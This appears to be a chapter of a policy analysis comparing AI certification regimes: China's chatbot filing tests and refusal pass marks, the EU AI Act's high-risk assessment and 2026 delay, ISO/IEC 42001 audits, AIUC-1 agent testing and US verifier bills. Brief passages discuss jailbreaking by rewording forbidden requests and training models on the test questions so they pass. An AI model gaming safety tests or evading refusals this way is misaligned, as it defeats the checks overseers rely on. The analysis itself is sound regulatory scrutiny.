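China's test for public chatbots has several pass marks, unlike New York's hiring audit, which has none. A company may not launch its chatbot until the national internet regulator accepts the results. Officials also try the chatbot themselves before release, which no authority did with the robotaxis in California or Texas.

### Who must register

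The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company or university keeps for its own use. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot or image generator.

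The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether a chatbot can launch publicly. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, describes the steps. The company assesses its own service and sends the CAC's provincial office a report, along with its user agreement, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with the moderation filters switched on and some without. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service. If they are satisfied, the national office does its own review and issues a filing number. Otherwise the company changes its documents or its model and applies again.

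Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It reports that an older filing for algorithms was largely a formality, but that the newer one for generative models could take several rounds of testing and retraining, which makes it in effect a licence. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. One lawyer said it was not really possible to fail, because a company can keep adjusting its model and trying again.

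If an app calls a model already on the list, its provider must register with the local office, supply test accounts and display the model's name and number in the app, but does not need a safety assessment report. A homework helper and a counselling app can therefore launch on the same model without a full assessment of either product, which risks judging each product by its model alone.

Providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

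### Checks on the training data

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, first set out the technical requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose chatbots have to pass the tests, helped to draft it. The new standard keeps nearly all the old numbers but moves many of them, including the refusal rates, to an appendix "for reference".

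The first limit applies to each source of data, such as a website or an open dataset. The company samples a source before collecting from it, and must not use it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit. "Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 of the 31 risks on the standard's list, including pornography, defamation and copyright infringement as well as political material.

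The company then filters all the data and checks the result in two ways. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean. Software scans at least 10% of the data using keywords or a classifier, and 98% of what it scans must be clean. The 2024 document set the 4,000-item minimum for the training data as a whole, while the 2025 standard sets it for each type of data, such as text or images.

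The manual check allows 160 bad items in 4,000, or 4%. At that rate, a training set of a billion documents would contain 40 million bad ones. The check can therefore expose careless filtering, but it does not keep forbidden material out of the model.

The software check has a higher pass mark but may be easier to pass, because a keyword search misses anything phrased in other words. A company that filters its data with a list of keywords and then checks the data with the same list will find almost nothing, even if the list misses a lot. The standard calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, but does not require a separate list for the check.

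### Questions, answers and refusals

Next, the company compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and medium that the service supports, and updates it at least monthly. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random for human review of the answers, and at least 1,000 for an automatic check. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The test applies to the model's raw output, so a company cannot pass by filtering a bad model's answers.

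Two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. One holds questions the chatbot should refuse, and the other holds questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. As with sensitivity and specificity in the skin-lesion example, it must meet both limits, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

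The regulator may ask for much more than these minimums. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

Suppose a new chatbot gives clean answers to 900 of 1,000 questions (90%). It refuses 286 of the 300 questions it should refuse (95.3%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%), so it passes all three tests. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on questions like those in the bank runs from about 8% to 12%.

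Because the pass mark applies to the observed rate, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 11% would still pass about one time in six. The standard does not limit the number of attempts, and if the company drew three fresh samples and reported the best, the chatbot would pass more than two times in five.

### What a 90% pass rate can hide

The 31 risks fall into five groups, which match the five sets of duties in Article 4 of the Measures.

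| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions in the bank | In the bank of questions to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity | 400 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 | Not required |
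| Rights of individuals | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 140 | Not required |
| Reliability in specialised uses | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 | Not required |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company chooses the subjects of the other 870.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern gender discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could give a sexist answer to every one and still score 97.5%. The sample might contain only 70 questions on the rights of individuals, so a chatbot could also get all of those wrong and still pass. Separate pass marks for each topic would prevent this, but they would require many more questions.

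Reliability gets the least attention. The standard requires a chatbot for medical information to have protective measures suited to the risk, but it sets no minimum accuracy for the chatbot's advice. The 40 questions are far too few to cover what patients might ask.

The pass rate is also a poor guide to what determined users will find. If each new wording of a forbidden request had an independent 10% chance of working, a user who tried 22 wordings would succeed about 90% of the time. At 1%, the user would need about 230 wordings for the same odds. Real users can succeed sooner because they learn from failed attempts and copy wordings that worked for others. Peter Gostev, then head of AI at the card company Moonpig, demonstrated an easy way to get a Chinese model to discuss sensitive topics, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

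A company may also train its model on the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and does not require different questions for the final assessment. Aviation regulators require the two sets to be separate. Updating the bank monthly helps a little, and the officials' own tests probably help more if the company has not seen the questions.

### Safety and censorship in one score

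These tests would work equally well with another list of forbidden content. A government could use the same question banks and pass marks to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide or from mentioning a massacre. China's list mixes the two purposes. Its first group includes both harm to the national image and terrorism, and a single failure rate covers both.

The rule against excessive refusals stops a company from making its chatbot useless, but it also pushes the company to train the model to give acceptable answers on political subjects instead of refusing. The 2024 document told providers to guide models towards "positive" content. The 2025 standard drops that instruction but still judges accuracy partly by agreement with "mainstream perception".

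Some of the protections would be welcome anywhere. Providers must get consent to train on personal information, let users keep their conversations out of training, and let guardians limit children's use. Chinese tests outside the standard also cover ordinary harms. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a benchmark from a state research academy with 400,000 prompts on subjects including privacy and users' psychological well-being. However, the 2025 standard omits an instruction for companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons. The instruction had no test attached, so removing it changed little in practice.

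A combined score is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of safety. The Decoder reports that a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%. The score probably measured mostly how well each model followed Chinese political rules, since GPT-4o is unlikely to have given dangerous answers 93% of the time. Publishing results for each of the 31 risks would let outsiders distinguish safety from political compliance, but the public list of filed services contains no test scores.

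### How Chinese models behave

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers about 8% to 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. An invented answer like this is not a refusal, and a tester looking for subversive content might well pass it.

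Neither weaker technology nor Chinese-language training data can explain the whole gap, because it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and switching to English changed refusal rates less than switching to a foreign model did. The ChatGLM version had the lowest refusal rate of the four and was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

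The refusal rates do not show that any company broke the 5% limit, since many of the 145 questions would belong in the bank of questions to refuse. The study also covers only politics, so it does not test whether registered chatbots are better than others at protecting privacy or avoiding discrimination.

American models are not a neutral baseline, because Chinese state media reach AI training data and can influence answers about China, according to a study in *Nature* reported by Fortune (2026). This can happen without any Chinese filing rule. But it would tend to make foreign models more like Chinese ones, so it cannot explain the gap that Pan and Xu found.

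### Updates, complaints and enforcement

After an "important" update, the provider must repeat its own safety assessment and keep a record. The standard does not define "important" and has no equivalent of the change control plans for medical devices. The Measures require providers to amend their filings, but the Cyberspace Administration of China reported only one changed filing in September and October 2026, compared with 133 new ones. Companies surely updated more than one model in that time, so most updates probably reached users after only an internal check.

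Providers must give the public a way to complain, set and publish their own time limit for responding, and report the outcome. If a provider finds illegal content, the Measures require it to stop generating the content, remove it, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and inform the authorities. The provider also needs enough monitoring staff for the size of its service, and their duties include keeping up with national policy.

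Providers also monitor users. Under the 2024 document, providers were to take measures such as suspending anyone who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, providers choose the threshold and announce it.

Officials can inspect a service, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and suspend it if the provider refuses to correct a fault. They also run campaigns against AI products already on the market. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, they took action against more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The number of products was more than six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's lists at the end of October. Some of these products may not have needed to register, but the figure suggests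 that many AI products reach the Chinese public without passing the pre-launch checks.

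## The EU AI Act: one set of requirements for high-risk systems in many sectors

The EU's AI Act applies the same requirements to AI in hiring tools, medical software, lifts and programs that mark exams. Unlike China's chatbot standard, which sets the number of questions and the pass marks, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the figures to companies and to technical standards. It became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so as of December 2026 no company has had to take a hiring tool through the process described here.

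### How a system becomes high-risk

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through the EU product laws that the Act lists, including those for medical devices, lifts and toys. The system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The skin-lesion classifier would normally qualify, because EU rules generally require a notified body to assess software that helps doctors make a diagnosis. A separate list covers aircraft, cars, trains and ships. The Act's requirements apply to these only through each sector's own rules, which is why EASA is writing AI rules for aviation.

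A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entry includes any system intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. How much weight an employer gives the program's score makes little difference, unlike in New York.

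A company can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs into a common format. The company makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a program that ranks applicants by their predicted performance remains high-risk.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these boundaries by 2 February 2026. It missed that deadline, the second it had missed for the guidelines, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. By June it had released a draft, which the law firm Arthur Cox describes in *EU AI Act* (2026).

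### A hiring tool on its way to a CE mark

Suppose a company sells employers a program that ranks job applicants using their CVs and questionnaire answers. The Act calls the company the provider and the employer the deployer. The requirements below come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The provider starts risk management by listing the ways the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and through foreseeable misuse. The tool might mark applicants down for career gaps, which are more common among parents and people who have been ill. Recruiters might reject everyone outside the top 20 without looking at their applications, even if the manual tells them not to. The provider reduces these risks as far as it can, then tests the tool against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. The provider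 also decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", as it must be.

**Data.** The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where employers will use the tool, so applications from French engineers would be a poor basis for ranking Polish nurses. Training a tool on past hiring decisions is also a problem because they record which applicants managers preferred, rather than who did the job well.

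To check for bias, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data, but the Act permits it for this purpose if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected. Even with permission, the provider may still lack the data, because applicants can decline to answer, as many do in New York.

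The provider then compiles a technical file describing the tool's design, data, training, tests and known limits. It must keep this file for ten years but doesn't have to publish it. The tool must also log events automatically so that someone can later trace what happened. Logs must be kept for at least six months, so an applicant who complains after a year may find the record of the decision gone.

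The human oversight requirement means that recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and ignore or reverse its rankings. A recruiter who sees only the top 20 of 2,000 applicants cannot correct a mistaken rejection, so the provider might have to design the tool to show a sample of the others.

The Act also requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions must state how accurate the tool is. It isn't obvious what to measure in hiring, since employers never learn how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The Act sets no minimum accuracy or impact ratio. If the tool selects women at 60% of the rate for men, the provider has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and may still be breaking discrimination law.

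Finally, the provider needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incidents. After the conformity assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. The CE mark on a hiring tool is the provider's own statement, not an independent certificate.

### Who checks

| System | Who assesses it before release |
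|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as hiring | The provider |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

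Under the procedure called internal control, the provider checks its own system, and no outsider has to review that work before release. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the technical file shows that the product complies, and that the development process and monitoring plan match the file.

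Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body gets full access to the training and test data and must run its own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. After approval, it audits the provider periodically.

The Act's preamble justifies internal control partly by certifiers' limited experience with such systems, and allows for more outside checks later. The concern is reasonable, because an inexperienced certifier could give false reassurance. But self-declaration works best where faults are discovered soon after sale, and applicants rarely find out that a program ranked them unfairly. New York requires an independent auditor to check one narrow measure, while the EU requires providers to examine far more but doesn't require anyone else to confirm their findings.

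For regulated products, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the existing procedure. A notified body that already assesses medical devices can also assess the AI in them, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements.

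### Changes and duties after release

A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either any change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan in the first assessment. Suppose the technical file says that the provider will retrain the hiring tool each year on new applications, and sets limits for the results. Retraining within those limits needs no new assessment, much like a change under an FDA change control plan. Adding video interviews probably requires one, and so does selling the tool to choose which employees to make redundant, because that is a new purpose. A bug fix that slightly reorders the rankings is harder to classify, and the provider makes the first judgement.

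An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs also becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, because it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. The original developer must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid these obligations with a sentence in its terms of use, and the employer would be responsible for a system it has no good way to examine.

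After release, the provider must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking of job applicants could count. The provider usually has 15 days to report from when it or the employer becomes aware of the incident, but only ten if someone has died and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must report sooner if it has already established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A single rejection will seldom reveal such a link, so the provider would need results for whole groups of applicants, usually from employers.

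National authorities can demand the technical file, order corrections or have a system withdrawn. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### What harmonised standards add

"Appropriate accuracy" is too vague for an engineer to test, so the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards that set out methods for meeting the Act's requirements. The Commission compares each finished standard with the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and can then list it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised" standard. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise.

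Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must justify it in the technical file. This gives standards committees a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint about the transparency of the AI standards work and the mix of experts on the committee. Engineers can agree on how to measure an error rate, but deciding how much unequal treatment of applicants is acceptable is partly political.

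The programme is well behind schedule. Slides from the Council of the EU show that the Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. This saves time, but a standard could give companies a presumption of conformity before its known faults are corrected.

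CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and appears to be the only one with that status so far. Others are to cover risk management, data, accuracy, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

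The draft standard released for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), requires the provider to write requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. The provider must test the system before release and judge whether the results are acceptable using "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures", but the draft sets no limits itself. The provider must also check its suppliers and be able to trace which businesses received each version of a system.

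For planned changes, the draft suggests recording the test limits for each update and the cumulative effect of all updates. A maker that did this would notice if five small losses added up, as in the example of the intensive-care monitor. But this is optional, since the draft says only that the documentation "can include" these records. The draft doesn't clearly require consultation either. One of its examples calls it "essential" to consult workers about a hiring tool, but the clause itself says only that providers "should consider" consulting the people affected.

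A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet only the Act's requirements for a quality management system. The hiring company could follow the standard fully and still have no agreed way to show that its tool is accurate enough or treats applicants fairly.

### An attempt at self-certification

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an attempt to certify a system while these standards were missing, using an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The system was the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads the viewer's expression and the film changes in response. The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt its model and then improved it.

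The catalogue covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers checked only reliability and fairness, for lack of time. The rebuilt model classified about 54% of faces correctly as angry, fearful, calm or surprised. Its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it considered all four emotions equally likely. The researchers also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

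*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

The model scored 1.38, close to the maximum for four emotions of ln 4, or about 1.386. The existing documentation reported accuracy but not confidence, so reviewing the paperwork alone would not have revealed this.

The researchers enlarged the model, added a third set of photographs and used software to label the faces by race, sex and age. The new model was right 68% of the time, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and its confidence rose to 79%. The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of photographs. The researchers treated the higher confidence as an improvement, but if 79% is the average over all the test photographs, the model is now overconfident by about ten percentage points. A better test would check whether the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

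Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for Black faces, which the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was only 46%. The researchers could not find more photographs of older people and argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. They recorded the gap as a known limitation and concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness criteria. A self-assessment like this depends heavily on how large a gap the assessor considers acceptable.

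Autischer and colleagues state that the exercise did not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the procedure that the Act requires before a provider can sign a declaration of conformity. They also left out four of the six areas and would have needed a quality management system and a monitoring plan. The Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics, so without harmonised standards to follow, a provider of such a system can't use internal control and must go to a notified body. The exercise still helped the developers find weaknesses, several of which they fixed.

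### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. With the standards unfinished, the EU amended the Act in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

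The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. Lawmakers argue that companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards and, in some countries, without a national authority. Each company would have spent money guessing what "appropriate" meant, and might have had to redo the work once the standards came out.

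The delay leaves the people these systems are used to assess without the Act's protections for longer. Companies that prepared on time also lose some of their advantage. A fixed date gives businesses certainty but does not ensure that the standards will be ready, and the standards programme has already missed two deadlines.

The delay also extends an existing exemption to more systems. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Copies sold later are also exempt if the provider sold at least one before that date. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to release early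 and leave a poor design unchanged. Most software changes often enough that the exemption may not last long.

Under the new, narrower definition of "safety component", a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not count. For example, a program that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but one that cuts waiting times normally would not. The distinction is sensible because a full assessment of the waiting-time program would not make anyone safer.

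Any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The lawmakers anticipated that a provider, who states the purpose, could describe a risky function as a convenience. The narrowing is therefore smaller than it first looks. But the maker usually has to judge what a failure would do, and it can get this wrong, as Boeing did with MCAS.

AI in industrial machines has moved to the list that contains aircraft and cars, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council wanted to avoid overlapping rules and cited the specific nature of the machinery sector. A maker of robot arms will have one set of rules to follow, and people who know the machines can define which errors are dangerous. Until the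 sector has its own AI standards, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show they comply.

If the Commission adopts the new requirements late, the AI Act's duties will not apply in the meantime. Machines would still face some regulation, because the Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning. Machinery law deals with physical safety, whereas the AI Act also protects people from discrimination and other violations of their rights. This difference should matter little for a robot arm but more for a machine whose cameras also record how fast each worker is going, although the AI Act separately lists systems intended to evaluate workers as high-risk.

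Medical devices, toys and lifts stay under the Act for now. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the laws for these products already give equal or better protection. In those cases it can limit the Act's overlapping requirements, as long as it does not reduce the overall level of protection. To do this, it will have to compare the Act with each product law requirement by requirement, probably before all the AI standards are finished.

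## Certifying the company: ISO/IEC 42001 and privately paid verifiers

Companies can show customers a certificate without waiting for the EU's standards. Since December 2023, they have been able to seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. The company chooses and pays an independent certification body to examine how the company runs its AI work, but certification doesn't require anyone to test the AI itself.

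### What the auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its AI systems and how those systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company can leave out a control if it writes down why. It also chooses how much of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that the certificate includes the team that makes the product.

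The first audit has two stages, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In stage 1 the auditor reads the company's documents and checks the design of the management system. In stage 2 the auditor interviews staff and inspects records, usually on site, to see whether the company follows its own procedures. Stage 2 usually takes one to three weeks, according to a separate article from the association. Once the company has dealt with any failures, it receives a certificate that lasts three years.

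A shorter surveillance audit follows in each of the next two years and covers only a sample of the controls. To renew the certificate, the company needs another full audit.

NSAI, Ireland's standards body, bases the length of an audit on how many staff work on AI, then adjusts it for the organisation and its systems. This makes sense for a management audit, since more staff means more work to check. But 20 people can run a model that millions use, and their audit may be short unless the adjustment is large.

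iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) sets requirements for how certifiers choose audit teams, calculate audit time and suspend or withdraw certificates. Accreditation against these requirements is recent, and in September 2025 the UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, was still running a pilot for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

### How a certified company can release a poor model

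Suppose a company sells a program that listens to doctors' appointments and writes the notes. Under its procedures, the company must test every new version before release, and a risk committee must approve the result. The committee allows serious errors, such as a wrong dose, in up to 5% of notes. When the company tests the new version, 16 of 400 notes, or 4%, contain a serious error. The committee approves the release, records the remaining risk and tells doctors to check every note.

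The auditor finds a written 5% limit, a test, a signed approval and a complaints process, so the company passes. A clinic with 50 appointments a day then gets about two seriously wrong notes a day. The company would have breached its procedures by skipping the test or by releasing a version with a 6% error rate without approval. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for medical notes or anything else. An experienced auditor might question the 5% limit, but the standard lets the company decide which risks are acceptable.

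The certificate is still useful to a buyer because it shows that this company knows its error rate, can trace a faulty version and has someone to answer complaints, which many software companies could not show. A hospital that wants accurate notes should also ask for the test results. In the EU, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with following EN 18286, the EU's own quality-management standard for AI.

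### The PIP breast implants

A manufacturer can also deceive the auditor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had examined the design documents and approved the company's quality system. The documents specified medical-grade silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial gel.

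TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little of the approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

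In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore argue that it had done its job even though it missed the fraud. French and German courts disagreed on whether it owed the women compensation. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

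PIP committed fraud, and most companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate presumably do not. But an auditor who sees only documents and staff cannot distinguish an honest company from one that hides its fraud carefully. Testing a few implants bought from a hospital would have been a better check than a ninth factory visit.

### AIUC-1: testing AI agents

Some newer private schemes do test the product. The best known is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the scheme's consortium, AIUC-1 includes more than 50 safeguards in six areas, an outside party runs tests every quarter, and the company must renew its certificate each year.

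According to Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the service, the company and an accredited auditor first agree on which agent to assess, and the auditor reviews how the agent is built. The assessment also covers the company's governance and includes adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. BSI, the British standards and certification company, sells a similar combination of testing and audit as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

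Certificate holders include the automation company UiPath, whose assessment covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*. Testers choose scenarios because they are difficult, so the results help expose weaknesses but are a poor basis for estimating how often an agent will fail in ordinary use. Even if an agent passed 2,000 scenarios drawn at random from its work, the 3/*n* rule from the driverless-car calculation would only put its failure rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. At 100,000 tasks a month, it could still fail up to 150 times a month.

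In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies on its public security register could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. Certification is voluntary, and the company seeking it pays for the audit. Passing gives no general protection from lawsuits, but it can help the company get insurance. AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone* reports that in February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs became the first to hold an insurance policy tied to the standard.

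An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests, because it pays when a certified agent causes an insured loss. It has much less reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim. For example, if an agent gives worse service to people with foreign names, few of them will find out and sue.

### Verifiers with a state's approval

Fathom, an American nonprofit, wants states to approve private "independent verification organisations". As Fathom describes the model, the state sets safety goals, the verifiers write technical criteria for meeting them, and AI companies choose whether to have their products checked. As an incentive, companies that proved they were following safety standards would get some immunity from lawsuits over possible harms, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

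An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers an affirmative defence in suits over personal injury or property damage, except where the harm resulted from intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the injured person proves the rest of the case, so a certified developer that had been careless could have avoided paying damages.

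Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version on 9 September 2026, together with a second bill, AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes criteria for designating verifiers and a register of AI auditors, but mentions no such defence. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

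| Where | What the measure would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Designate verifiers and register AI auditors | Signed; from 2029 only registered auditors may do the audits it covers |
| Illinois | Make the largest AI developers commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries | Signed; starts on 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia | Study whether to set up a system of verifiers | Signed in April 2026 |
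| Connecticut | Let companies volunteer for verification against state goals | Passed by both chambers |
| US House of Representatives | Require audits of large developers twice a year by state-licensed verifiers | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

An earlier version of the Virginia bill (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) would have licensed verifiers, but the legislature settled for a study, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification* explains. The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*, an article by the software vendor Airia, is the source for the federal draft's requirement.

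### When the company chooses its auditor

Under ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and the Illinois law, the company picks its own auditor. An auditor that fails a client may lose that client's business, and other companies may avoid an auditor with a reputation for strictness.

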